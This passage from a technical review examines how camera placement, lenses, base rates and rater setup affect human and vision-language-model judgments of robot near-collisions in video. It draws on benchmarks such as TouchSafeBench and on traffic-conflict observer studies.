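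The rater also has to notice the right frame. If the nearest parts of the robot and person are small enough to treat as points, the clearance in the example stays below 0.12 m for only 0.09 s, which is two or three frames at 30 frames a second. Pausing the clip gives the rater time to inspect them but removes the motion. When Moharrer and colleagues showed eight people single frames from the road videos, the viewers' ability to tell hazards from ordinary traffic was 0.68 on a scale where 0 means guessing, compared with 2.24 for people who watched the videos. Each still appeared for less than half a second and the two tasks differed somewhat, so the effect of losing the motion may be smaller than this difference. It is probably still best to let raters watch the clip at normal speed and then step through it frame by frame.

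## How camera placement changes what a rater can see

A camera doesn't show the part of a gap or movement that lies along its line of sight, so its position determines which part is missing. When a robot heads straight for someone, the gap and the robot's velocity point the same way, and a camera at the side shows both in full. When the robot passes someone, as in the example, the gap at the closest moment is at right angles to the base's path, so a camera aimed horizontally can show either the gap or the speed at full size, but not both.

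### From the side

From a camera 4 m to the side, the robot's base crosses the picture at the full 375 pixels per second. When the front of the base is 1 m short of the person, the gap in the picture is 250 pixels, and a rater can watch it shrink. The gap reaches zero when the front of the base draws level with the person. The two outlines then overlap until the base has gone by, so the clip doesn't show how closely the robot passed the person.

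This view also hides whatever sticks out from the robot towards the person. A tray that overhangs the side of the base by 0.10 m would touch the person, but it would hardly change the robot's outline because it points along the line of sight. An elbow that swings out sideways is just as hard to see, whereas a load that sticks out in front or behind shows up clearly.

### From behind the robot or the person

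A camera that looks along the path shows the gap beside the base, but it shows the base's speed only as a change in apparent size. The table gives the apparent gap for two cameras, each 4 m from the person. One is behind the person, in line with the middle of their back, and the other is behind the robot, in line with the middle of the base. The base is 0.5 m long and 0.5 m wide.

| Position of the front of the base | Clearance | Gap from behind the person | Gap from behind the robot |
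|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m short of the person | 1.00 m | 1 pixel | none |
| 0.5 m short | 0.51 m | 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Level | 0.10 m | 15 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 0.5 m past (rear of the base level) | 0.10 m | 25 pixels | 25 pixels |

In both views, the visible gap between the robot and the person widens as the robot gets closer, although a rater may expect it to shrink during a dangerous approach. Early in the approach, the body nearer the camera covers part of the other, and their outlines separate only as the robot's base comes alongside the person.

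People seem to rely on the visible gap between two objects to judge when they will meet. In *Allocentric time-to-contact and the devastating effect of perspective* (Both, Hecht and Landwehr, 2014), participants watched an object move towards a stationary pole, from viewpoints all the way round the scene, and predicted when it would hit. Their accuracy varied with the viewing angle. The researchers concluded that participants had relied mainly on the gap as it appeared in perspective, and less on the growth of the object's image.

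In *Different motion cues are used to estimate time-to-arrival*, Calabro, Beardsley and Vaina (2011) distinguish the cues people use when an object crosses their view from those they use when it comes towards them. Approval rates for clips filmed from the side may therefore not be comparable with those for clips filmed along the robot's path, even if the robot behaved identically in both.

A camera behind the robot can miss a load or gripper held out in front. If the base carries a box that sticks out 0.3 m ahead of it, the robot's body may hide the box completely, yet at a closing speed of 1.5 m/s the box reaches the person 0.2 s before the base does. A camera behind the person misses their face, chest and hands, which a robot arm is most likely to approach.

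### Cameras on the robot

Suppose the camera is at the front of the base, in the middle, facing forwards, with a picture 1,280 pixels wide. The nearest edge of the person is 0.35 m to the side of the camera's axis. It leaves the picture when

1,000 × 0.35 / Z = 640

which gives Z = 0.55 m. The clearance at that moment is 0.56 m, and the person is out of frame for the rest of the pass. A lens with half the focal length would keep the person in view until the clearance was about 0.29 m, still almost three times the minimum.

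The sides and rear of the base never appear, which matters when a robot turns because the corners of a square base are further from its centre than its sides. If the example base turned on the spot beside the person, its corners would sweep out to 0.354 m from its centre. The person's nearest edge is 0.35 m from the centre, so a rear corner could hit them without the person appearing in the clip.

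A wrist-mounted camera has a good view of whatever the gripper is reaching for. Because it moves, it also provides the parallax that a fixed camera lacks. Tau gives the time until the camera reaches a person, but the fingertips arrive sooner. If the camera is 0.25 m from the person's shoulder, the fingertips are 0.15 m ahead of the camera and the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, tau is 0.5 s and the fingertips arrive in 0.2 s. The robot's elbow and base are out of frame, and either could be closer to someone than the gripper is.

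A camera on a robot's head usually shows both hands and the space between them, but an object the robot is carrying can block much of the view. A box 0.4 m wide, held 0.4 m in front of the camera, covers 1,000 pixels of the picture's 1,280-pixel width and could hide a small child standing behind it. A camera on the person's head shows a robot approaching from the front, and tau then gives the time until the robot reaches the person's head. This camera shows little of the person's own body and doesn't show a robot approaching from behind.

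### From above

An overhead camera does best on the example because the gap and the motion are both horizontal. From 4 m directly above the gap, it shows the gap as 25 pixels wide and the motion as 375 pixels per second. But it doesn't show height, so a gripper that passes half a metre above a seated person's head, or one that is coming down, looks the same as one that touches it.

Few rooms have space for a camera 4 m above a robot. If the camera is 2.4 m above the floor and the person's shoulders are at 1.4 m, the picture covers only 1.28 m at shoulder height. The person can also block the view. If the camera is half a metre from the gap, on the person's side, and the top of the base is 0.4 m high, the near shoulder hides the gap and 0.4 m of the base's 0.5 m width. Shoulders, table tops and the arm can easily hide feet and low robots.

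### Camera height

The height of a camera affects how far away things look. A rater can judge a robot's distance from the point where its wheels meet the floor only if the rater knows the camera's height. A rater who assumes a height of 1.5 m when the camera was at 1.0 m would place a robot at 6 m instead of 4 m. The rater would overestimate a gap in depth by the same factor, judging 0.10 m to be 0.15 m.

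*The Ups and Downs of Camera-Monitor Systems* (Bernhard and Hecht, 2020) reports two experiments on cameras and monitors meant to replace cars' wing mirrors. In one, 30 students judged the distance to a following vehicle in computer-generated pictures, with the camera at heights from 5 cm to 2.55 m. When the pictures did not include the students' own vehicle, lower cameras made the following vehicle look further away, especially at short range. The effect almost disappeared when the back of their own vehicle was in view.

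In the other experiment, 20 students judged photographs that included their own car, and they gave shorter estimates when the camera was at 60 cm than at 95 cm. They also judged the gap between two cars, one behind the other, a task closer to a rater's. They overestimated this gap by 31% on average, and most when the cars were close together. Bernhard and Hecht caution that shadows were available in only some of the photographs, and that the second car was sometimes hard to see. The gaps were also 5 to 23 m, far larger than those that matter beside a robot.

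The researchers recommend a high camera with part of the vehicle in view. On a robot, that would mean keeping part of the robot in the picture. However, a high camera may make speed harder to judge accurately. Bernhard and Hecht cite van Erp and Padmos's driving study as finding that people slightly underestimated speed from higher positions.

Viewing height also affects how people judge timing. *Effects of distance and eye-height on time-to-contact estimates* (2014) reports five experiments in which 62 observers predicted when two objects would collide. They responded relatively earlier when they saw the scene from lower down or further away, so a low or distant camera might make raters expect contact sooner. A patterned ground made practically no difference, so raters may not use floor tiles to judge speed unless told to.

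### Wide and long lenses

A lens with a shorter focal length takes in a wider angle and magnifies less. In *Distance perception in photographic displays of natural settings*, Kraft, Patterson and Mitchell (1986) showed 24 people slides of outdoor scenes taken with 17, 24, 28 and 48 mm lenses. The shorter the focal length, the further away the objects seemed. The lens did not affect how far apart objects looked across the picture.

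Long lenses make people and objects at different distances look closer together than they are. Banks, Cooper and Piazza (2014), in *Camera Focal Length and the Perception of Pictures*, give the example of a baseball photograph in which the pitcher and the batter look much too close together. They report that lens effects like this occur in video as well as in still pictures. Cooper, Piazza and Banks (2012), in *The perceptual basis of common photographic practice*, describe photographers choosing lenses to compress or expand a scene.

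A simple model predicts this pattern. Suppose a viewer knows the sizes of the robot and the person, and interprets every picture as if the focal length were 1,000 pixels. If the real focal length is f, then

judged gap in depth = true gap in depth × 1,000 / f

The table applies this to a person 1.70 m tall standing 1 m behind the base, with the camera moved to keep the base 125 pixels wide.

| Focal length | Distance from camera to base | Height of the person in the image | Judged gap |
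|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pixels (wide) | 2 m | 283 pixels | 2 m |
| 1,000 pixels | 4 m | 340 pixels | 1 m |
| 2,000 pixels (long) | 8 m | 378 pixels | 0.5 m |

Erkelens shows two photographs, taken at focal lengths of 36 mm and 72 mm, in which the traffic signs near the camera appear the same size. A house behind the signs appears smaller in the 36 mm photograph and looks further away.

The review *Craniofacial superimposition* points out that only the camera's position changes the perspective, and that a longer lens used from the same spot just enlarges part of the scene. A different lens can still mislead the viewer. If the camera stays at 4 m and the focal length is halved, the base is 62.5 pixels wide, so the model puts it at 8 m and the person behind it at 10 m, again a gap of 2 m. A gap across the view stays correct in the model, as Kraft and colleagues found.

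For near-collisions, the model predicts that a wide lens makes a 0.10 m gap in depth look like 0.20 m and doubles the apparent speed of a robot moving along the line of sight. The robot would therefore seem to pass farther from the person, and faster, than it really did. Real viewers presumably allow for the lens to some extent, and the experiments did not test gaps this small.

### Cropping and resolution

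Software often crops video before anyone rates it, which narrows the field of view without changing the size of anything in the picture. *Wider is better but sharper is not* (Bernhard, Klem and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of cropping by showing 51 volunteers photographs of a car 10 to 60 m away, for two seconds each. Some of the photographs were cropped from a 67-degree field of view to 50 or 33 degrees.

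The volunteers underestimated the distance by 19.6% on average, and each step down in picture width shortened their estimates by about 3 m. One explanation is that people judge distance by following the ground outwards from nearby, and cropping removes the nearest ground. A crop drawn tightly around the robot and the person would remove it too.

Resolution mattered less. In a second experiment by Bernhard and colleagues, 35 people watched a car approach for 1.5 s and pressed a key when they thought it would have reached a line on the road. They overestimated the time by 11% on average. Their estimates were shorter with coarser pictures, but did not change significantly once the picture had at least 480 × 270 pixels on a 7-inch screen. The researchers suggest that people leave themselves a safety margin when they can't see well.

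These results suggest that a sharper picture does little to help a rater judge timing. Resolution matters more for seeing small gaps. If software shrinks a picture from 1,280 pixels wide to 480, the 25-pixel gap in the example becomes 9 pixels, which motion blur or compression can easily hide.

### Judging distance from a moving robot

In Weidensager and colleagues' telepresence study, participants often thought a robot would fit through a gap that was too narrow. They also had to drive the robot to a stated distance from an object. By the researchers' measure, the 16 participants overestimated distance in this task by 10.7% on average (SD 17.8%). They greatly overestimated at 0.7 m but slightly underestimated at the longest distances. When they stated distances in words, they underestimated 0.7 m by 13.5%. The same person can therefore err in opposite directions at the same distance, depending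 on whether they drive the robot to that distance or estimate it in words.

Weidensager and colleagues attribute the overestimates to low cameras. Bernhard and Hecht found the same effect in pictures without a visible vehicle, but hardly any effect of camera height when the vehicle was visible. A 360-degree camera on top of a robot would normally show the robot, as in the pictures with a visible vehicle.

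In half of the trials, participants also had a grid to help them judge distance, though some found it hard to relate to the scene. The grid did not significantly change either kind of distance estimate. For the gap that was 4 cm too narrow, 43.8% of judgments were correct with the grid and 31.3% without it. Yet 11 of the 16 participants thought the grid had helped, and the researchers suspect that it gave them false confidence.

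### A second camera at right angles

With one camera at the side and another behind the robot, whatever lies along one line of sight lies across the other. Each view sets its own minimum for the clearance, based on the angle α between the outlines and the distance r to the nearer body. Both minimums hold, so the larger one applies:

clearance ≥ the larger of r₁ · sin α₁ and r₂ · sin α₂

Pythagoras' theorem can combine the gaps measured from the two cameras only if the actual gap is horizontal. When a gripper hangs 0.30 m directly above someone's hand, both cameras show the same 0.30 m, but the theorem would give 0.42 m.

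In the example, a rater needs both views to guarantee a gap throughout the pass. When the base is 1 m short of the person, the outlines overlap in the rear view, but the side view guarantees about 1 m. When the front of the base is level with the person, the side view guarantees nothing and the rear view guarantees 0.06 m. If the nearest part of the person is treated as a point, the larger of the two guaranteed distances never falls below about 0.05 m during the pass.

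Combining two views works only if the rater compares them at the same instant. If the side view runs 0.2 s late, it shows the base 0.30 m short of the person when the base is already level with them, and the rater would credit the robot with three times its real clearance. A rater who knows that the clips are out of step can still take the smallest guaranteed clearance from each whole clip and use the larger of the two, but in the example both are zero. A flash of light that appears in both clips can line them up to within about a frame.

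Two synchronised views can also fail together. If a gripper reaches between someone's arm and chest, the arm may hide the gripper from the side camera and the person's back may hide it from the rear camera. If the base drives diagonally, at 45 degrees to both cameras, its outline overlaps the person's in both views when the person is beside the middle of the base, even with a clearance of 0.10 m. An overhead camera would show that gap. More views also give a rater more to watch, and the next section includes scores for one and several views from the benchmark TouchSafeBench.

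### The view that feels most like being there

Some researchers choose a camera angle by asking which one feels most realistic. In the first of two studies in *A Video-Based Crowdsourcing Study on User Perceptions of Physically Assistive Robots* (Li and Seifi, 2025), a robot arm wiped the forearms of 16 participants, moved a blanket off their legs and pulled a sleeve up their arms. After each task, participants watched clips of it from a first-person view, a long shot, a close-up and a combination of all three, each with and without sound. They rated how similar each clip felt to the real experience, from 1 (totally different) to 9 (the same).

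Every type of clip averaged at least 7, and the differences between camera angles were not statistically significant. In interviews, eight of the 16 participants preferred the first-person view, three the long shot, two the combination and one the close-up. Twelve preferred to hear the robot. Li and Seifi therefore used first-person clips with sound in their second study, in which 110 people rated the robot online.

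The similarity ratings do not test whether viewers can judge distance. Nobody had to estimate a distance or a speed, and the arm always moved at 3 cm/s. Participants had also just felt the robot touch them, so they already knew how close it came, whereas a rater has only the clip. A realistic first-person view is also limited to what the person could see, so it would not show a base that passed 0.10 m behind the person's back.

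## How often raters miss a collision or a near-collision

The false-approval rate is the share of near-collision clips that raters approve. A developer may instead want to know the share of approved clips that contain a near-collision. The same ratings can give 30% for the first measure and less than 1% for the second.

### Two rates from the same answers

Suppose raters watch 1,000 clips, 20 of which contain a near-collision. These numbers are invented:

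| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision clips | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Safe clips | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| All clips | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |

Raters approved 6 of the 20 near-collisions, a false-approval rate of 30%. Those 6 were about 0.7% of all 888 approvals. A developer who quoted only the 0.7% would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how many of the near-collisions had been approved.

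The 0.7% is low mainly because near-collisions are rare. Let π be the share of all clips that contain a near-collision (the base rate), m the false-approval rate, and a the share of safe clips that raters approve. Then

share of approvals that are false = πm / (πm + (1 − π)a)

With m = 30% and a = 90%, as in the example, this gives:

| Base rate of near-collisions | Share of approvals that are false |
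|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 25% |

The raters are equally good in every row, but a developer could make them look ten times more reliable by adding 9,000 clips of the robot driving around an empty room.

By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that a clip contains a near-collision by m/a, where m is the share of near-collisions that raters approve and a is the share of safe clips they approve. This ratio doesn't depend on the base rate. Here it is 0.3/0.9, or a third, so an approval lowers the odds from 1:49 (20 near-collisions to 980 safe clips) to 1:147. If raters approved near-collisions as often as safe clips, the ratio would be 1 and their approval would carry no information about safety.

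Accuracy is a poor measure of raters when near-collisions are rare. The raters in the example judged 896 of the 1,000 clips correctly, or 89.6%, but someone who approved every clip without watching would score 98%. *FailBench* (2026), a test of thirteen automatic detectors of robot failure, reports balanced accuracy for this reason. *WAtcher* (2026) reports the share of hazards detected, the share of safe actions accepted, and the mean of the two, which is the balanced accuracy. The raters would score 80% on this measure, and someone who approved every clip would score 50%.

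Reviewing the rejected clips can also mislead a developer. The raters in the example already pass 30% of the near-collisions, but only 14 of their 112 rejections contain one, so seven out of eight rejections look like mistakes. The developer might conclude that the raters are too strict and tell them to be more lenient.

The table of base rates assumes that m stays the same however rare near-collisions are. This is probably too optimistic, because people tend to miss more of what they seldom see. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed answers from drivers who watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second. The share of hazards the drivers missed was about twice as high when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. With feedback after each answer, this held even for the most dangerous quarter of the hazards.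 The effect was smaller without feedback.

If raters of robots behave the same way, a false-approval rate of 30% measured on a set that is half near-collisions might rise to 60% in ordinary use. If 2% of ordinary videos show near-collisions, the share of approvals that are false would rise only from 0.7% to 1.3%, so a developer who tracked only that share might not notice the change.

### Raters who know what to look for

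A literature search found no study that measured how often people approve near-collisions in video of a real robot, though one may exist. The search found figures only from simulated robots or from an AI model used in place of a human rater.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging of these in *SafeStage*. They built 97 simulated tasks that a robot arm can complete either safely or unsafely. In one, the arm has to put a coffee can on a plate, but the can is holding up a bottle, which falls if the arm moves the can first. Reviewers watched 240 videos of such tasks. They read the safety requirement for each one and labelled the video safe or unsafe without seeing the simulator's result.

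The researchers used these labels to check the simulator, but the simulator's records can also be used to check the reviewers. Their percentages correspond to 167 videos in which the simulator recorded a violation, and the reviewers passed 7 of them, or 4.2%. In 57 of the 167, the arm committed the violation while carrying out the task, for example by hitting an obstacle or carrying something heavy too close to a pair of glasses. The reviewers passed 3 of these 57, or 5.3%.

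Ordinary raters would probably do worse than these reviewers, who knew which hazard to look for and had reason to expect a violation, since about 70% of the videos contained one. Many of the violations also left visible evidence, such as a toppled can, whereas a close pass leaves none. None of the violations involved a person. Luo and colleagues caution that brief contacts and small clearance violations may be hard to see in such videos, so they don't treat the human labels as error-free.

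### TouchSafeBench

The closest study to judging a robot near a person is TouchSafeBench, from *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026). It uses 2,940 episodes generated in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of furnished homes. The robot is a four-legged Spot with an arm, 1.0 m long and 0.5 m wide. In half of the episodes it follows a walking person, and in the other half the robot and the person move objects in the same space. At every step, the simulator records whether the robot is touching the person or the surroundings, so nobody has to label contact by eye.

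Four cameras film each episode. One is on the robot's gripper, one is on the person's head, and the other two follow the robot and the person from above. Each clip has three frames from each camera. In the contact task, the rater decides whether the robot is operating safely, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the warning task, the rater decides whether the robot is about to collide with the surroundings, about to collide with the person, or neither. Each task has 450 clips, 150 for each of the three answers.

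The safe clips include near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 m of the person but didn't touch them. The 1.5 m is the distance between the centres of the two bodies, so the gap between them could be anything up to about a metre.

One human expert judged all 900 clips once, without access to the answers. The expert saw only the gripper and head camera views for 600 clips, and all four camera views for the other 300. Three vision-language models judged the same clips: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the last of which was trained for robotics. In another test, the models received only an overhead map of the rooms with the paths of the robot and the person drawn on it.

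Wang and colleagues score the answers with F1, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of real contacts that the rater reported, and precision is the share of reported contacts that were real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for collisions with the person. The last column is the share of near misses for which the rater wrongly warned of a collision with the person or the surroundings.

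| Rater | Views | Touching the person (F1) | About to hit the person (F1) | Alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Gripper and head | 77.6 | 69.0 | 46.9% |
| Human expert | All four | 88.1 | 82.9 | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gripper and head | 61.5 | 53.3 | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | All four | 72.6 | 60.2 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Map only | 39.0 | 60.5 | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gripper and head | 50.0 | 59.9 | 64.0% |
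| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All four | 68.2 | 62.0 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Map only | 33.0 | 55.7 | 28.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Gripper and head | 53.7 | 42.3 | 34.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | All four | 47.7 | 35.1 | 34.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Map only | 12.9 | 55.7 | 6.0% |

### What the expert's scores imply about misses

F1 is not a miss rate, but it does limit how high the miss rate can be. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, and then

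recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

With the gripper and head cameras, the expert caught at least 0.776/1.224 = 0.63 of the contacts with the person, and so missed at most 37%. With all four cameras, the expert missed at most 21%. The expert could have missed none if every error was a false report of contact.

The true figures were probably below these limits. In 22 of the 150 clips labelled as contact with the surroundings, the robot was also touching the person. The expert almost always answered "person" for these, and the scoring counted that as an error, which lowered precision. In some of the misses, the expert may also have noticed a contact but thought the robot had hit the furniture, and a rater who did that would still reject the clip.

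These limits apply to contact. TouchSafeBench can't provide a false-approval rate for near-collisions because it counts near misses as safe. The expert was asked whether a collision was about to happen. With two cameras, the expert raised an alarm on 46.9% of the near misses, and the benchmark scored every alarm as a mistake. If the task had been to reject any pass within 1.5 m, those alarms would have been correct and the other 53% of answers would have been false approvals. But the expert may have seen clearly how close the robot was in those cases and still answered "no" because no collision was about to happen.

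With all four cameras, the expert raised an alarm on only 22.2% of the near misses, presumably because the expert could see more easily that the robot would miss. A better view can therefore lead people to call more close passes safe when they are asked only about contact.

The evidence that the extra cameras helped is weaker than the scores suggest. Only one expert took part, doing the two conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The alarm rates correspond to 15 of 32 near misses with two cameras and 4 of 18 with four, and a difference that large could be due to chance.

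The way the researchers chose the frames could also have helped the expert. In the contact task, a clip of the robot touching the person always consists of three consecutive frames, a thirtieth of a second apart, while the frames of a safe clip are usually much further apart. An annotator might have noticed that three almost identical frames tended to mean contact.

On the other hand, three frames are far fewer than a rater normally gets. A 1.5-second video at 30 frames a second would have 45. Only the last frame of a human-contact clip shows the contact. The simulated cameras also magnify less than the one in the example. Their focal length is 320 pixels, so a 0.10 m gap at 4 m would cover at most 8 pixels instead of 25. A rater watching an ordinary clip could do better or worse than this expert.

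The expert had the most trouble with contact between the robot and its surroundings, scoring an F1 of 34.2 with two cameras and 60.2 with four. Wang and colleagues explain that no camera covers the robot's whole body and that light contact leaves no visible trace. It might be just as hard to see a robot brush the back of someone's jacket, at least if the person didn't react.

### Vision-language models as raters

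The expert was more accurate than every model in both tasks, with two cameras and with four. On average, the models were right about 39% of the clips in which the robot was touching the person. They didn't call all the rest safe, because some of the wrong answers named the surroundings instead of the person.

The models treated near misses very differently depending on the question they were asked. In the contact task, they correctly accepted an average of 79% of near misses as safe. In the warning task, where the researchers selected near misses by the same rule, they accepted an average of 44%. A developer who uses a model as a rater could therefore change its approval rate considerably just by asking whether the robot "is about to hit" someone instead of whether it "is hitting" them.

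Gemini Robotics-ER raised the fewest false alarms of the three, but it also had the lowest scores for imminent collisions with the person when it used the cameras. Its training for robotics apparently made it less likely to raise an alarm without making it better at telling a collision from a near miss.

Depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance from the camera, didn't help either. Adding them to the colour pictures from the gripper and head cameras changed GPT-5.5's score for contact with the person from 61.5 to 61.3, and using depth images alone reduced it to 46.9. To judge the gap between the robot and the person from a depth image, the model would have to work out where the robot's body is relative to the camera, and the researchers gave it only a description of the robot in words.

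Some of the models' explanations show why they missed collisions. When a wall filled the gripper camera's view, one model judged that the robot's body was further back, although the gripper is part of the robot. Others reported a collision only if one object visibly bent or entered another, which these cameras can rarely show. Models also made the opposite error, treating a person who looked close as in danger even if they were outside the robot's path.

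The map reduced false alarms for all three models. On imminent collisions with the person, they scored close to, or better than, they did with the cameras. But they were poor at recognising actual contact from the map, probably because it marks only the centre of each body. The simulator also supplied exact positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

A better prompt seems unlikely to fix the models' errors. Wang and colleagues tried rewording the question, shuffling the answer letters and asking for an answer without reasoning, but none of these made GPT-5.5 significantly more accurate. When they asked it the same question twice, its answer changed on about one clip in ten. Newer models may do better.

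### The test on real recordings

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of a real wheeled robot moving among people indoors, to find out whether the simulator's graphics had caused the errors. The people wore head-mounted cameras, and a motion-capture system measured where everyone was. The robot never touched anybody, so the researchers asked about near-collisions, using the 1 m limit from Manglik and colleagues. The test used 25 clips of near-collisions and 25 safe clips. In 12 of the safe clips, the robot's closest distance to a person was between 1 m and 1.5 m.

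GPT-5.5 called 8 of the 25 near-collisions safe, a false-approval rate of 32% (95% confidence interval roughly 17% to 52%). This was the only such rate found in the search for real robot video. The model also flagged 16 of the 25 safe clips, so its overall accuracy was 52%, no better than guessing.

GPT-5.5's 32% miss rate is only slightly better than chance. The model raised an alarm on 33 of the 50 clips, or 66%, and picking 33 clips at random would have missed 34% of the near-collisions on average. Applied to the invented set of 1,000 clips, its error rates would give about 6 approved near-collisions and 353 approved safe clips. About 1.8% of its approvals would be false, compared with 2% if every clip were approved unwatched. Ordinary footage would contain fewer difficult safe clips than this test did, so the model might approve more of the safe clips, and its approvals might be somewhat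 more reliable.

GPT-5.5's mistakes came from misjudging distance. It had to estimate the distance in metres between the robot and the person for each frame, and its verdict followed from those estimates in 49 of the 50 clips. But the correlation between its estimates and the motion-capture measurements was only 0.24. In 6 of the 20 frames in which the robot was more than 2 m away, the model estimated a distance of less than 1 m.

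The model did better when the frames were further apart than the 0.1 s used in this test. In a second test, it saw frames taken 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 s before the robot came within 1 m, and had to predict whether it would. Accuracy rose to 66% and the correlation to 0.44, and the model missed 5 of the 25 near-collisions. In half a second, the robot can visibly grow or shift in the picture, so the model can judge from its movement without knowing the exact distance. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look for unsafe robot actions in household video, likewise found that an intermediate rate of 5 frames a second worked best, because lower rates missed brief hazards and higher rates added noise.

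In the second test, GPT-5.5 predicted a near-collision in 8 of the 13 safe clips that showed no close encounter. The wearer had often turned away, so the robot was out of the picture. The researchers suspect that the model treats a robot it can't find as approaching. A human rater might well assume that an unseen robot is not approaching.

### An experiment that would settle it

Measuring the false-approval rate for human raters would require real footage with known clearances, some of which already exists. In *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sampieri, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues (2022) used three synchronised cameras at 25 frames a second to record 20 people working beside a robot arm. The recordings include 226 genuine collisions. Software located the workers' joints to within about 25 mm on average, accurate enough to tell a clearance of 0.10 m from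 one of 0.40 m. To calculate clearances, experimenters would have to subtract the thickness of the limbs, because joints are inside the body.

Other collections could add variety. *Exploring 3D Human Pose Estimation and Forecasting from the Robot's Perspective* (2024) contains motion-capture recordings of people with a real Spot. *LiHRA* (2025) pairs safe versions of a task, such as handing over a box, with versions in which the arm hits the person. These pairs allow a close comparison, but the person was acting and knew the collision was coming, and raters might pick up on that.

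A mannequin could replace the person in the fastest and closest passes, because nobody should have to stand 0.10 m from the path of a base moving at 1.5 m/s for an experiment. The robot would drive past the mannequin with clearances from 0.05 m to 1.5 m while cameras filmed from the side, behind and above. A mannequin doesn't flinch or look round, so these clips would lack some of the cues that a real person gives.

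Each rater should see a given pass from only one camera, because a view from behind would reveal what the side view hides. The experimenters should set the threshold for a near-collision in advance. If they record the clearance for every clip, they can plot the approval rate against clearance, and readers who prefer another threshold can get the figure they need from the curve.

A rater might approve a near-collision because the gap looked wide, or because it looked narrow but acceptable. A study could separate these causes by having one group of raters approve or reject clips as usual and giving another group an explicit rule, such as rejecting any clip in which the robot came within 0.30 m of the person. If only the first group approved many near-collisions, better instructions might be enough. If both groups did, the raters couldn't see how narrow the gap was, and instructions wouldn't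 help. Both groups should have a "can't tell" button, with those answers counted separately.

Trained annotators in *RoboGaze* (2026) agreed well on whether a generated robot video contained a failure, scoring 0.74 out of 1 for agreement. But raters can make the same mistake, so their agreement can't replace measured clearances.

To test whether the effect that Song and Wolfe found applies to robots, some raters should see near-collisions rarely, in perhaps 2% of clips, and others should see them often. Raters should not learn whether their answers were right, because they seldom find out in ordinary work.

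The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the true false-approval rate is 30%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 323

independent judgments of near-collisions. Judgments of the same clip are not independent. If k raters judge each clip and their answers correlate at ρ, the number of judgments has to be multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 10 raters per clip and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, which makes about 1,200 judgments of 120 different near-collisions. Each rater's own habits would push the number up somewhat further.

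At a base rate of 2%, a rater has to watch 1,000 clips to see 20 near-collisions, so collecting 1,200 judgments of near-collisions would take 60 raters. At 5 seconds a clip, each rater would need just under an hour and a half. That is a modest amount of work for a laboratory that already pays people to rate thousands of clips, and filming the clips would probably take more work than rating them.

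Developers who collect preferences instead of approvals could pair each near-collision from the same footage with an otherwise similar clip in which the robot passes farther away. Raters who can't see the difference would choose the near-collision about half the time. Choosing it more often would mean that they preferred it, perhaps because a robot that passes close to people also finishes sooner.

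## Evidence from traffic observers and from live robot trials

Road-safety researchers have used observers to judge near-collisions since the late 1960s. Crashes at any one junction are so rare that it can take years to find out whether the junction is dangerous, so observers count near-collisions, called traffic conflicts, instead. Researchers have checked some of these judgments against measurements from film. Robot researchers have asked people to judge the same robot approach in person and on video. Neither kind of study gives a false-approval rate for robot clips, but together they help to show whether that rate is likely to be high or low.

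### How the Swedish technique works

Lund University developed one of the oldest methods in the 1970s, and Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, explain how to use it. An observer stands beside a junction and watches for road users on a collision course, meaning that they will collide unless one of them brakes, swerves or does something else to avoid it. When somebody does, the observer estimates that road user's speed at that moment and their distance from the point where the collision would have happened. A printed table then gives the time to accident:

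time to accident = distance to the collision point / speed

A car that starts braking at 30 km/h, 10 m from the collision point, has a time to accident of 1.2 s. In 1983, Swedish observers classed a conflict as serious if this time was below 1.5 s. The current method also takes account of speed, because a faster vehicle needs longer to stop and does more harm in a collision.

Observers train for a week, practising on video and at the roadside and comparing their scores. At a new site they measure the distances between landmarks, and they may use a radar gun to learn the usual speeds. Laureshyn and Várhelyi cite calibration studies as proof that trained people judge speed and distance consistently, but they don't say how large the remaining errors are.

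Errors in judging distance and speed can cancel or compound each other. If a car is 10 m away and travelling at 30 km/h, the time to accident is 1.2 s. An observer who overestimates both figures by 20%, at 12 m and 36 km/h, still gets 1.2 s. An observer who judges the car to be 12 m away and travelling at 24 km/h gets 1.8 s, and so rates a serious conflict as minor. The second case is more of a concern for people rating robot videos, because a clip filmed along the robot's path tends to make its approach look slow.

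### Conflicts that trained observers left out

In the summer of 1983, teams from eight countries watched the same three junctions in Malmö, Sweden, at the same time, each using its own method, for 47.5 hours in all. The organisers had considered sending the teams film instead, but most teams did not normally work from film. The organisers used video only to match up the teams' records afterwards and to take measurements.

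*The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) reports 973 conflicts recorded by at least one team. The Swedish team recorded 93 of these and the British team 387. Four or more teams recorded only 111 of them.

Many of the 973 were minor, so the researchers selected the 111 conflicts that at least half the teams had recorded, along with six others that at least one team had rated as severe. Even among these 117, every team left some out:

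| Team | Selected conflicts the team did not score | Share of the 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 19% |
| Germany | 26 | 22% |
| Finland | 35 | 30% |
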